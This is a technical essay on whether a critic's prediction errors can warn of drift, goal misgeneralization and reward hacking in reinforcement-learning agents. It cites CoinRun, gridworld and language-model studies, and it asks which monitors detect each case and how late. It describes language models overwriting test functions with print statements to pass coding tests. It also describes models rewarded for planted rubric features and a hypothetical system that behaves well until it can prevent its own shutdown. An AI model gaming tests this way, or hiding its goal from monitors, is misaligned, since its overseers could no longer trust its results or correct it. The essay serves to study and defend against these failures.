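A change can also be harmless only at first. A worn bearing may alter a robot's movements for weeks before it reduces reward, and an engineer would want an early warning. A dynamics model could in principle give one, but it was slow to detect gradual drift in OOD-RL-Bench. Although it had the best AUROC, it took 326 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 81.

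For a deployed agent with a measured reward, it seems best to run both kinds of monitor and respond to them differently. If a novelty alarm occurs without any value-prediction surprise, operators could investigate and make the TD-error chart more sensitive, for instance by restarting its CUSUM at half the threshold. A run of negative TD errors would justify stopping the agent whether or not anything looks unfamiliar, because the agent is already losing reward or the critic predicts that it will.

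OOD-RL-Bench offers an easy way to test this division of labour. Mittag and colleagues have published the trained agent, the flight records already include the rewards, and the framework accepts any detector that can learn from normal flights and score each step. If a monitor takes the agent's highest Q-value as the value of a state, the telescoping identity implies that the five recorded faults should leave the discounted sum of TD errors exactly unchanged in flights that run to their natural end. The squared errors could still rise sharply. The four live faults would show how quickly the signed errors respond when the agent actually flies worse.

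## Can it reveal that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal?

A critic can expose a wrong goal only if it predicts reward that the agent then fails to earn. Researchers have studied goal misgeneralization most closely in the video game CoinRun, where the critic learned a wrong goal of its own. An alarm based on the critic's errors would probably still go off, but long after the agent had run past the coin it was supposed to collect.

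### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In all these levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the far end, and they generally ignored the coin.

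An agent like this often gets the coin anyway, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it touched the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that kept moving right and jumped at random touched it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and then made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost exactly the same reward as before, which suggests it had been hitting coins by chance.

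In more than half of the levels, an agent with the wrong goal earns the full reward by accident, so a monitor can't detect the wrong goal from the rewards in those levels.

### What the critic had learned

The critic could have valued the coin even though the actor ignored it. Langosco and colleagues tested this on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's output was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the output. In these maps, the end wall was at least as prominent as the coin, though they caution that the maps alone can't rule out some influence from the coin.

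In a second test, they let the agent pass through the end wall. In a typical run, the predicted value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. If the actor had followed the critic, the agent would have stayed there or come back, but it went through the wall all 114 times it got there. Neither the actor nor the critic had learned to pursue the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, even though they shared all but the last layers of a neural network.

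The image test is evidence against using value-prediction surprise to detect a wrong goal. When the agent jumps over the coin, the reward is zero and the predicted value hardly changes, so the TD error is also close to zero. If the critic shares the proxy goal, the TD error doesn't reveal the mistake when it happens.

The inconsistency between actor and critic looks more promising, because the predicted value falls once the agent is through the wall, and a fall without reward means a negative error. But going through the wall would also set off the alarm for an agent with the right goal that was fetching a coin on the other side. With an ordinary solid wall, the actor and critic both favour moving right until the agent gets there, so there is no inconsistency to detect.

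### The errors in one level

No published study gives the TD errors for such a run, but we can calculate them under a few assumptions. Suppose the coin lies 20 steps from the start and the wall 35. The discount factor is 0.999, as in the original experiment. The critic is frozen, and its predictions don't depend on the coin. It predicts 9 beside the wall, because in training one attempt in ten still failed there. (The 9 is only illustrative, since Langosco and colleagues normalized rewards during training and the real critic's outputs are in different units.) Further back, the prediction is 9 multiplied by 0.999 once for each step left to the wall.

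The agent jumps over the coin, reaches the right-hand wall and stays there. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind the agent. In the original version of the game, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

| Stage | Steps | TD error at each step | Total |
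|---|---|---|---|
| Running to the wall, past the coin | 35 | 0.999 × next value − current value = 0 | 0 |
| Jumping at the wall | 964 | 0.999 × 9 − 9 = −0.009 | −8.7 |
| Time-out | 1 | 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 | −9 |

In a real run, the first row would be noisier. Discounting over 35 steps lowers the value by only 3.4%, so it can't explain why the critic's output was much higher near the end. The risk of dying on the way probably accounts for part of the difference. If so, clearing each obstacle would produce a small positive error, and the occasional death would produce a large negative one.

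The parcel robot's error of −10 came immediately because the failed handover ended the episode. In CoinRun, the level continues when the agent reaches the wall without finding a coin. The critic's training included little data from waiting at the wall, because levels normally ended there. In the image test, its output near the end of the level stayed high even without a coin. In effect, it keeps predicting that the reward is about to arrive.

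The drift of −0.009 per step could provide an earlier warning, but only if the other errors are very small. Suppose they are independent, and a two-sided CUSUM is tuned to this exact drift and set for one false alarm in 10 million steps. By Siegmund's approximation, the delay is about 37 steps if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the delay is about 2,500 steps, and the level times out long before then. Timing how long a level continues after the agent reaches the wall might work better than either chart, and it doesn't require a critic. Training levels usually ended soon after that point, so another 50 steps would be unusual.

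The large error at the time-out also depends on how the code handles time-outs. Training code often treats a time-out as an interruption and uses the critic's prediction in place of the rewards that would have followed, which is called bootstrapping. A monitor that does the same gets a final error of −0.009 instead of −9. The operator would then see only the slow drift, even though the agent had earned nothing.

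If the agent happens to touch the coin early, at step 20, the critic's prediction is about 8.9, so the error is 10 − 8.9 = +1.1. An ordinary success beside the wall gives +1, so the two look almost the same on the chart. Missing the coin and timing out gives −9, but so does dying beside the wall, so a single missed coin looks like an ordinary failed attempt.

Only the average over many levels reveals the problem. If the agent touches the coin in 59% of levels and gets an error of about −9 in the rest, the large errors average 0.59 × 1.1 − 0.41 × 9, or about −3 per level. In training they averaged 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This drop would be easy to detect, but so would the fall in the success rate from 90% to 59%, which an operator can measure without a critic. The critic would be more useful in a task where the achievable reward varies widely between episodes.

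### Would another warning signal come sooner?

Trinh and colleagues measured when other signals fire in the same game, in ask-for-help experiments that did not use a critic. They ran a CoinRun agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever a signal fired, an expert agent that had trained on such levels chose the next action. They set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in ordinary training levels and compared the signals at equal rates of asking for help.

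Five triggers measured how uncertain the actor was, for example by the probability of its most likely action. All five raised the success rate, with no significant difference between them. But most requests came when the agent had reached the far wall, and few when it encountered the coin. In the assumed episode above, the first negative TD errors also appear at the far wall. The actor's uncertainty may be the faster signal, since it seems to rise when the agent reaches the wall, while the TD errors accumulate at −0.009 per step.

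Two other triggers used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact region containing the normal data and scores new cases by their distance from its centre. One used the game's images and the other used the agent's internal features. Both did better than the uncertainty triggers, though the one using raw images did only slightly better. Neither beat asking for help at random, which did about as well as the anomaly detectors and clearly better than the uncertainty triggers. This is probably because many random requests came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

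To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained help-seeking policies directly on levels with moved coins, an option a real operator would rarely have. A policy given the raw images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy given only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second policy mostly asked near ledges, where many coins lay, and did not respond to the coin itself. Both policies did far better than asking at random.

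The researchers conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If the two agents learned similar features, this would also explain the critic's behaviour in the image test. A critic that reads the actor's features can't respond to something those features leave out, and a better chart of the critic's errors wouldn't change that.

A later benchmark, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), also found that simple signals are hard to beat. It compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, in 19 environments. Confidence scores computed from the actor's outputs clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 of them. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than three environments. The benchmark includes CoinRun, but only with a shift from easy levels to hard ones, which mainly tests ability. The success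 of confidence scores therefore doesn't show that they can detect a competent agent with the wrong goal, since such an agent may be quite certain of its actions until it reaches the wall.

*VLAConf* (2026) tests a signal closer to a critic in robotics. The signal is an estimate of the probability that a robot will complete its task, which is the same as an undiscounted value function with a reward of 1 for success. The robot's policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the estimate was low, an expert took over briefly, once per attempt. With an actual help rate of 10%, success over 300 attempts rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, and the method did better overall than Deep SVDD, a fixed-time trigger and a random trigger. A value-like prediction can therefore help warn of failure. But the test did not involve a wrong goal, and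 the trigger was a low prediction rather than a prediction error.

### When does a wrong goal cause a surprise?

Value-prediction surprise can detect a wrong goal in time only if someone measures the intended reward during deployment, the critic predicted more of that reward than the agent earns, and the shortfall appears before the harm is done. Known examples of goal misgeneralization meet these conditions to very different degrees. Nobody has published the critics' errors in these cases, so the predictions below are inferences from how the agents behaved and what they earned.

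| Example | What the agent does | Likely surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Bad guide | Follows a bot that visits spheres in the wrong order | Negative at each wrong sphere, unless the critic anticipates the penalty |
| CoinRun | Runs past the coin to the wall | Very small until the time-out |
| Shields | Keeps collecting shields after destroying the monsters | Possibly none |
| Trees | Chops until almost no trees are left | Negative once the trees run out |

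The agent with the bad guide is the most favourable case. Following the guide led to reward during training, so a critic would probably predict reward here too. Instead, the agent receives one penalty after another, which would show up in a chart of TD errors from the first wrong sphere onwards.

The shield example shows the opposite problem. In the grid of apples and monsters, the agent kept collecting shields when there were no monsters left. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained in long episodes. But it also stopped losing reward to monsters, so its total may have matched or exceeded what its critic predicted. In that case, the wrong goal would lower the agent's reward without causing any negative surprise.

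This happens because surprise compares what the agent earned with what the critic *predicted*, while the cost of a wrong goal depends on what the agent *could have earned*. The second comparison gives a quantity called regret:

regret = best achievable expected return − the agent's expected return

The two are equal only if the critic predicts the best achievable return. If it predicts less, the monitor misses some of the loss.

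In the tree example, the warning comes late. In the main experiment, the agent eventually recovered after clearing its environments of trees. But when Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and no later correction could bring them back. The reward was accurate throughout, but the agent kept earning it for chopping until no trees were left.

Reward design also affects the speed of detection. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses mazes in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. If an agent stalls in a place where its critic predicts quick success, each step produces an error of about −0.1, a tenth of the reward for success. The drift in the CoinRun calculation is only about a thousandth of that game's reward. A penalty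 for each step would make stalling much easier to detect, although it also changes what the agent learns.

### Would a different critic notice the coin?

One remedy is to train a second critic, with its own network, on levels that place the coin in different positions. This critic would not inherit the actor's features, and the varied positions could teach it to take the coin into account. Its usefulness would depend on which agent's behaviour it learns to predict.

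Suppose the critic learns from runs of the deployed agent. This agent collects 59% of moved coins, so the critic predicts a value of about 5.9 at the start of a level with a moved coin. Its errors then average zero, as they do for any accurate critic, and the operator would learn more from the low prediction than from the errors.

Now suppose it learns from an agent that does fetch the coin. Its prediction is highest next to the coin and falls as the distance grows. If the value beside the coin is 9, running one step past it gives an error of

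0.999 × (0.999 × 9) − 9 = −0.018

The error is tiny because the coin is still within reach, and the critic's estimate is based on the agent turning back. After 15 more steps in the wrong direction, the errors add up to only about −0.27. So with a discount factor this close to 1, even a critic with the right goal produces only small errors when the agent passes the coin. The error would be large only if the agent could not get back to the coin. If it dropped off a high ledge, for example, the error would immediately be about −9.

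But the monitor's critic can use a different discount factor from the agent's. With γ = 0.9, the first step past the coin gives 0.9 × (0.9 × 9) − 9 = −1.7, which is much easier to detect. However, such a critic puts little value on anything more than a few dozen steps away. An operator could run several critics with different discount factors, though this would cause more false alarms. Nobody seems to have tried this on a misgeneralizing agent.

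A more basic objection is that data good enough to correct the critic would often correct the actor too. Langosco and colleagues found that goal generalization improved greatly when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. Mazes can require more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

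*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) measured how much variety in training levels agents need to learn the intended goal in three new gridworlds. With standard training, agents kept the proxy goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. Below these thresholds, the data contained evidence against the proxy goal, but too little to change the agent. An engineer could train a separate critic repeatedly on those rare levels, but the same repetition would also help the actor. A separate critic therefore makes most sense when the operator cannot retrain the agent, for instance because another company supplied it.

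### Disagreement between models

Another remedy needs no examples of moved coins. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many models that all fit the training data and deferring to a human whenever they disagree. With critics, the monitor would raise an alarm when some predict a high value near the wall and others predict it near the coin. The researchers warn that requiring all the models to agree may make the system too cautious.

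CoinRun suggests the opposite danger, that the critics may all agree on the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralized behaviour when they repeated training from different random starting points. Critics that differ only in their starting points will probably all learn to value the wall, because it is easier to learn than the coin and predicts reward just as accurately. Ensemble disagreement did reveal unfamiliar states in the gridworld and LunarLander experiments, but to reveal the wrong goal in CoinRun, the critics would have to disagree about the coin, which perhaps none of them represents.

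Armstrong and colleagues got around this by forcing the models to differ. Their system first learned which situations brought reward in ordinary levels. It then processed the first 50 steps of 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two hypotheses that both fit the training data. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewarded getting the coin.

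| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The person only had to choose between two images, one typical of each hypothesis. The retrained agent turned back for the coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. These results make forced disagreement the most promising remedy tested on CoinRun so far, although the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The algorithm belongs to the researchers' company, Aligned AI, and the paper does not explain it in enough detail to judge whether it would find the right pair of hypotheses in a more complex world.

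A monitor could use the same idea without retraining the agent. It would run one critic for each hypothesis and sound an alarm when the agent's actions raise one critic's prediction and lower the other's. The alarm could come as the agent passed the coin, well before the time-out. As with the separate critic, the effect would be small unless the critics used a lower discount factor than the agent.

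### Comparing returns across situations

An unexplained run of low returns could mean that the agent has the wrong goal or that the task has become harder. Comparing the agent's performance across situations can distinguish the two. If the agent succeeds whenever the coin is by the wall but fails in equally difficult levels where the coin is somewhere else, a wrong goal is much more likely to be the cause.

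Abdel Sadek and colleagues made such a comparison in a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. They kept the walls and the starting point fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped the agent's return for each. Agents with weaker training succeeded in fewer positions. A map like this shows what the agent pursues much more clearly than an average return or a chart of TD errors.

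They also used regret to choose training levels. Their simpler method estimated regret as the highest return achieved on a level minus the agent's latest average return there. In most experiments, this method found levels that exposed the proxy goal and trained the agent more on them. A deployment monitor could use the same formula, with the highest past return in place of the critic's prediction.

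Using the agent's best past return to estimate the best possible return failed in Keys and Chests, where the agent earns reward by opening chests with keys. Training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was valuable. The levels that exposed the proxy goal had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that had learned to collect keys wasted time on ones it didn't need. High returns were hard to achieve by chance on these levels, so the best past return was a poor guide to what was possible, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. An estimator that calculated the true best return worked well, but it needed an algorithm that could solve each level exactly, and an operator who had such an algorithm for a real task might not need the agent.

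Splitting the results by situation also requires knowing which features to split by, and these are hard to guess. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But when Brown and Young trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour.

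Brown and Young placed 108 agents in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, which makes a test before deployment worthwhile. Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal object. An engineer who retrains an agent after an alarm should therefore test it again with the old proxy present, because low TD errors on the new task would not show that the old goal was gone.

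In small tasks, an engineer may be able to read the goal directly from the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained in a gridworld where the goal and the lava never move. The tree's rules solve that one layout but show that the agent has not learned the general task. This check needs neither reward nor a critic, but the policy must be simple enough for a person to read.

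### Is a late alarm worth having?

If the agent repeats its task often and each mistake does little harm, a late alarm can still prevent most of the damage. Suppose the failure rate in CoinRun rises from 10% to 41% when the coins move. The information per level, in the sense used for CUSUM, is

0.41 × log(0.41/0.10) + 0.59 × log(0.59/0.90) = 0.33

With one false alarm per 1,000 levels, the simple delay formula gives a delay of log(1,000)/0.33, or about 21 levels. The agent would miss about nine coins in that time. A parcel robot would similarly have to repeat about nine deliveries.

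The case is stronger for a fleet, because copies of the same agent share the same wrong goal and operators everywhere can learn from failures in one building. If 1,000 copies each played one level with a moved coin, about 410 would fail instead of the usual 100, an increase that would be obvious without a control chart. But every copy could have made the mistake once before the first result came in. Introducing the agent in a few places first would preserve most of the benefit of learning from each other's failures.

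The delay is much longer if the revealing situations are rare. If the coin has moved in only 1% of levels, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to about 10.3%, and the same formula gives a delay of roughly 130,000 levels. With a false alarm every 1,000 levels, the operator would have no practical way to recognize the real one. Charting the levels with moved coins separately would bring the delay back to about 21 of those levels, but the operator would need to suspect already that the coin's position mattered. A general novelty detector might not pick out these levels either. Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between their feature-based detector's requests and whether the coin appeared in the middle of a level.

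A late alarm is also useless when a single failure is intolerable, as in the example where the trees never grew back. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical worst case in which a capable system has the wrong goal, knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down, and behaves exactly as intended until it can prevent the shutdown. Until then, its rewards would match the critic's predictions, and the first large prediction error would come when the operator could no longer act on it.

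## Can it mark the start of reward hacking?

CoinRun's reward was sound, so a return below the critic's prediction meant that something had gone wrong. A reward hack instead makes the agent earn more than the critic predicted, so the prediction errors turn positive. If the agent discovers the hack while the monitor is running, those errors can mark when the hacking started. But they fade as the critic learns, and they never appear if the agent learned the hack in training. An agent that gets better at its intended task produces the same errors.

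### Three robots and one faulty scanner

A parcel robot that is still learning might discover by accident that the faulty scanner gives the reward again for the same parcel, for example when one slips from its gripper. The first repeat produces a prediction error of +9, and the errors shrink to zero as the critic's prediction for the desk rises from 10 to 100.

A robot with frozen weights can't learn the trick, but it may still trigger the fault. Suppose an office installs the scanner after training, and the robot's usual way of putting parcels down makes them bounce. Every bounce earns a credit that the critic didn't predict. Because the critic never adjusts, the positive errors continue until somebody repairs the scanner. This makes the hack about the easiest kind to detect.

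Frozen agents with more flexible policies can exploit loopholes less by accident. NIST, the US standards agency, cites cases in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, saw models raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. These models were presumably frozen, since an evaluation doesn't normally update a model. But they may well have learned to do this in training, in which case a critic from that training might already have predicted some of the payoff.

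If the scanner was faulty during training, the critic predicts 100 at the desk from the first day of deployment and the chart stays flat. Surprise appears only when somebody repairs the scanner, because a step at the desk then earns nothing and has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. The operator therefore gets no alarm about the cheating, only one about the repair.

### How fast the surprise fades

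A critic might keep one number for each situation and, on every visit, move it 5% of the way towards the latest result (a learning rate of 0.05). After a sudden gain, each visit leaves 95% of the previous error, so half of the surprise is gone after about 14 visits and 90% after 45, since 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.10.

A CUSUM has to reach its threshold in that time. The table shows how high its total climbs if we ignore noise and use the common slack of 0.5. Gains are in standard deviations of the error.

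| Sudden gain | Visits with an error above 0.5 | Highest CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 28 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 32.5 |

The textbook threshold is 5. By Siegmund's formula, raising it to about 15 gives an average of 10 million observations between false alarms. With a frozen critic, the textbook chart detects a gain of one standard deviation after about 10 observations. With this learning critic, the same gain fades before the running total reaches 5, so only noise could trigger the alarm. A gain of two standard deviations is just large enough to bring the total past 15.

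Slow hacks are harder to detect. Suppose the gain grows by 0.01 standard deviations on every visit. The error settles where the critic's correction matches the growth, at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The CUSUM then loses 0.3 per visit on average and keeps falling back to zero. After 1,000 visits the gain has reached 10 standard deviations, but the error is still 0.2.

One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the critic from the start of deployment and chart its errors as well. In the slow case, the copy's error passes 0.5 after 50 visits, and the CUSUM reaches 5 about 30 visits later. However, the copy's errors also reflect every legitimate improvement since deployment, so the operator has to replace it occasionally. The new copy's predictions will already include the reward from any hack that nobody has noticed yet.

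The operator can also chart the prediction. For this simple critic, the errors add up to the change in the prediction divided by the learning rate, so past errors remain visible in the prediction. A desk whose predicted value has climbed from 10 to 100 still looks suspicious long after the errors have gone.

The surprise fades more slowly when the robot repeats the hack at every step, because the critic's target then includes the critic's own rising prediction. Each update removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of the error, where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that fraction is 0.5%, so 90% of the surprise takes about 460 steps to fade instead of 45. Real critics are neural networks that learn from batches of experience, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how long a given agent's surprise would last.

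### An honest improvement looks the same

Average signed surprise measures only the change in the measured return, but a hack differs from a genuine improvement in its effect on the intended return.

A coding experiment makes the problem concrete. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nobody told them to. (The training method compared several answers to the same problem instead of using a critic.)

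Suppose a model's programs always compile, which earns 0.5, and legitimately pass the tests 10% of the time, which earns another 3. An accurate critic would predict a reward of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. A correct solution earns 3.5, so the prediction error is +2.7. A wrong solution with a rigged test function also earns 3.5 and produces the same error, so no chart of these errors can separate the two, however sensitive it is.

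*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about learned reward models. Genuine and exploitative answers can both score highly, so the score alone is not enough to detect reward hacking.

Whether the rise is sudden or slow doesn't reliably distinguish hacking from honest learning. The propped-open fire door gives the robot an honest gain all at once, and hacks can grow very slowly.

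### When hacking begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking started, so nobody can measure how late a detector was. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as judge and scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The researchers used two judges, one that gave an ordinary score and one that added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The trained model received only the sum, but the researchers could see both parts.

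They placed the onset of hacking at the first training step where the average bonus had passed a threshold and enough of the high-scoring answers had the planted feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, on an instruction-following dataset (VerInstruct) and a medical one (HealthBench).

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Onset step |
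|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. On each dataset, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforced such features along with the good answers that contained them. This makes monitoring harder, because the hacks that start earliest are also the hardest to distinguish from real improvement.

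In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the rigid format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. If the format's share of all answers grew at the same pace, the average reward rose by 0.05 over those 140 steps. A critic that corrected 5% of its error per training step would lag behind that rise by only about 0.007. Since the bonus on any single answer is either 0 or 0.5, a monitor would have to average a great many answers to detect such a small lag.

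Hacking can start before it succeeds, as it did in Wu and Tang's models. From the first step, many answers overwrote the test function, but they replaced it with real tests that the models' own programs failed, so these attempts received little reward. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to honest attempts, which rarely worked on medium and hard problems. They then resumed overwriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became the dominant approach. The pattern held for both models in five runs with different random seeds.

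A chart of positive surprise would probably have shown little until about step 25, because hacking didn't increase reward before then. The lull in the middle would also have been a poor reason to be less concerned.

The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but the other solved fewer and did return. When the researchers limited how many correct answers per step could influence training, hacking returned sooner with a lower limit. If this carries over to agents that learn in use, a shift that makes the task harder would deserve attention for a second reason, which is that a hack could follow the run of negative errors it causes.

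In a similar open LeetCode environment, another small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of answers before training. In every training run with the loophole, the model began hacking within about 80 to 100 steps, and afterwards it hacked 79% of the time. In a further 14% of answers, it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. Those answers would have earned full reward anyway, so no reward statistic could reveal the tampering.

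### What a second signal could be

The most direct addition is an independent measure of the intended result. For Wang and colleagues, this was the ordinary judge's score, and the gap between the two scores revealed the hack. That judge has its own biases, so its score only approximates quality. For the parcel robot, the equivalent is phoning recipients to ask whether the parcel arrived.

Older work compared behaviour instead. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards. In five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of these it fell abruptly. In one task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for high average speed. Small models merged the cars into traffic, while larger ones stopped them on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast but left the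 passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

Because such changes came with little warning, the researchers set up a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector gets one trusted policy of moderate quality and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. Their baseline detectors measured how differently the two policies would act in the situations the unknown policy reached. The table gives AUROC for two of them, one based on the average of these differences and the other on their range.

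| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging: speed instead of travel time | 23 (7) | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID rules: political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.595 | 0.881 |

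Neither detector worked in every case, and the samples are tiny. Distance from a trusted policy also shares a weakness with surprise, since a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better.

The researchers trained the traffic and COVID agents with PPO, so all the agents had critics, but none of the baselines used them. An agent's own critic would have been little use because each agent had learned its hack in training. The trusted policy's critic would be more informative. On a hacking agent's runs, its errors would add up to the extra flawed reward that the agent earned compared with the trusted policy. The same would be true for an agent that outperformed the trusted policy without hacking, so someone would still have to check how the agent earned the extra reward.

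For language models, internal activations look promising. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in the model's activations. The resulting "shortcut" direction separated hacking answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions built the same way for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The method needed no examples of hacking code, though the test covered only two small models and one kind of hack. Beigi and colleagues instead read the reward model's activations, using a classifier trained against a second model that searches for exploits.

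Another option is to have an AI agent read the training logs. Wang and colleagues built one that is given the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the two judges' separate scores. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a feature that has spread, and narrows down when the spread began. Its best version missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps late on the slow-growing format. General-purpose coding agents missed by 33 to 70 steps.

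Simpler monitors that judged each step separately failed to detect the hack in three of the six runs. Giving them the total score didn't help, and in the three runs where they did detect the hack, it raised their combined error from 217 to 300 steps. This evidence is indirect, since a raw score isn't a prediction error, but it fits the argument that more information about measured reward doesn't solve the problem. The log-reading agent works backwards from later answers, so its good results show how well it can date a hack afterwards, not how soon it would raise an alarm.

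An operator who suspects a particular loophole can also close it and watch the errors. If a reliable scanner replaces the faulty one for a day, an honest robot's errors stay near zero and a cheating robot's fall to −10 per step. The alarm triggered by a repair is otherwise misleading, but here it helps identify cheating, even if the robot learned the hack in training. Researchers have proposed "evaluator stress tests" to detect this kind of gaming, but Wang and colleagues note that the existing work doesn't cover rubric-based training.

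### Deciding whether to learn from a surprise

Surprise can also trigger an investigation before the agent learns from the surprising event. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes such a method, MCVL. MCVL applies to agents that train on samples from a memory of *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Besides the usual value estimates, the agent has a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward for an action. The agent first trains both on data that contain no hacking.

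When a new transition arrives, MCVL works as follows:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two are close, the transition goes into memory without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent. One trains on the existing memory, and the other trains for equally long with the new transition included in every batch.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states, in the real simulator or in a learned model of it. The score is the discounted sum of *predicted* rewards over n steps, plus the current value estimate for wherever the run ends.
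4. If the copy that used the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition goes into memory. If it scores worse, MCVL discards the transition and restarts the episode.
5. The real agent then takes an ordinary training step.

For example, in Box Moving, a small gridworld, the agent steps on arrows to move a box, with a reward for moving it up and a penalty for moving it down. A cell at the bottom also gives 5 points when pressed, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. The reward model wasn't trained on the 5 points, so it scores a policy that collects them as one that keeps moving the box down, and MCVL rejects the transition. In another version, the 5 points are at the top, where collecting them doesn't interfere with the task. The reward there is just as surprising, but MCVL accepts it and the agent learns the best policy.

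This method comes closest in the literature to using value estimates to distinguish reward hacking from real improvement. The prediction error only triggers a check, and the decision depends on whether the behaviour that the new reward encourages still looks good by the old standards. A simpler variant, which discarded every transition with a surprising reward, also lost useful experience and never reached the best policy.

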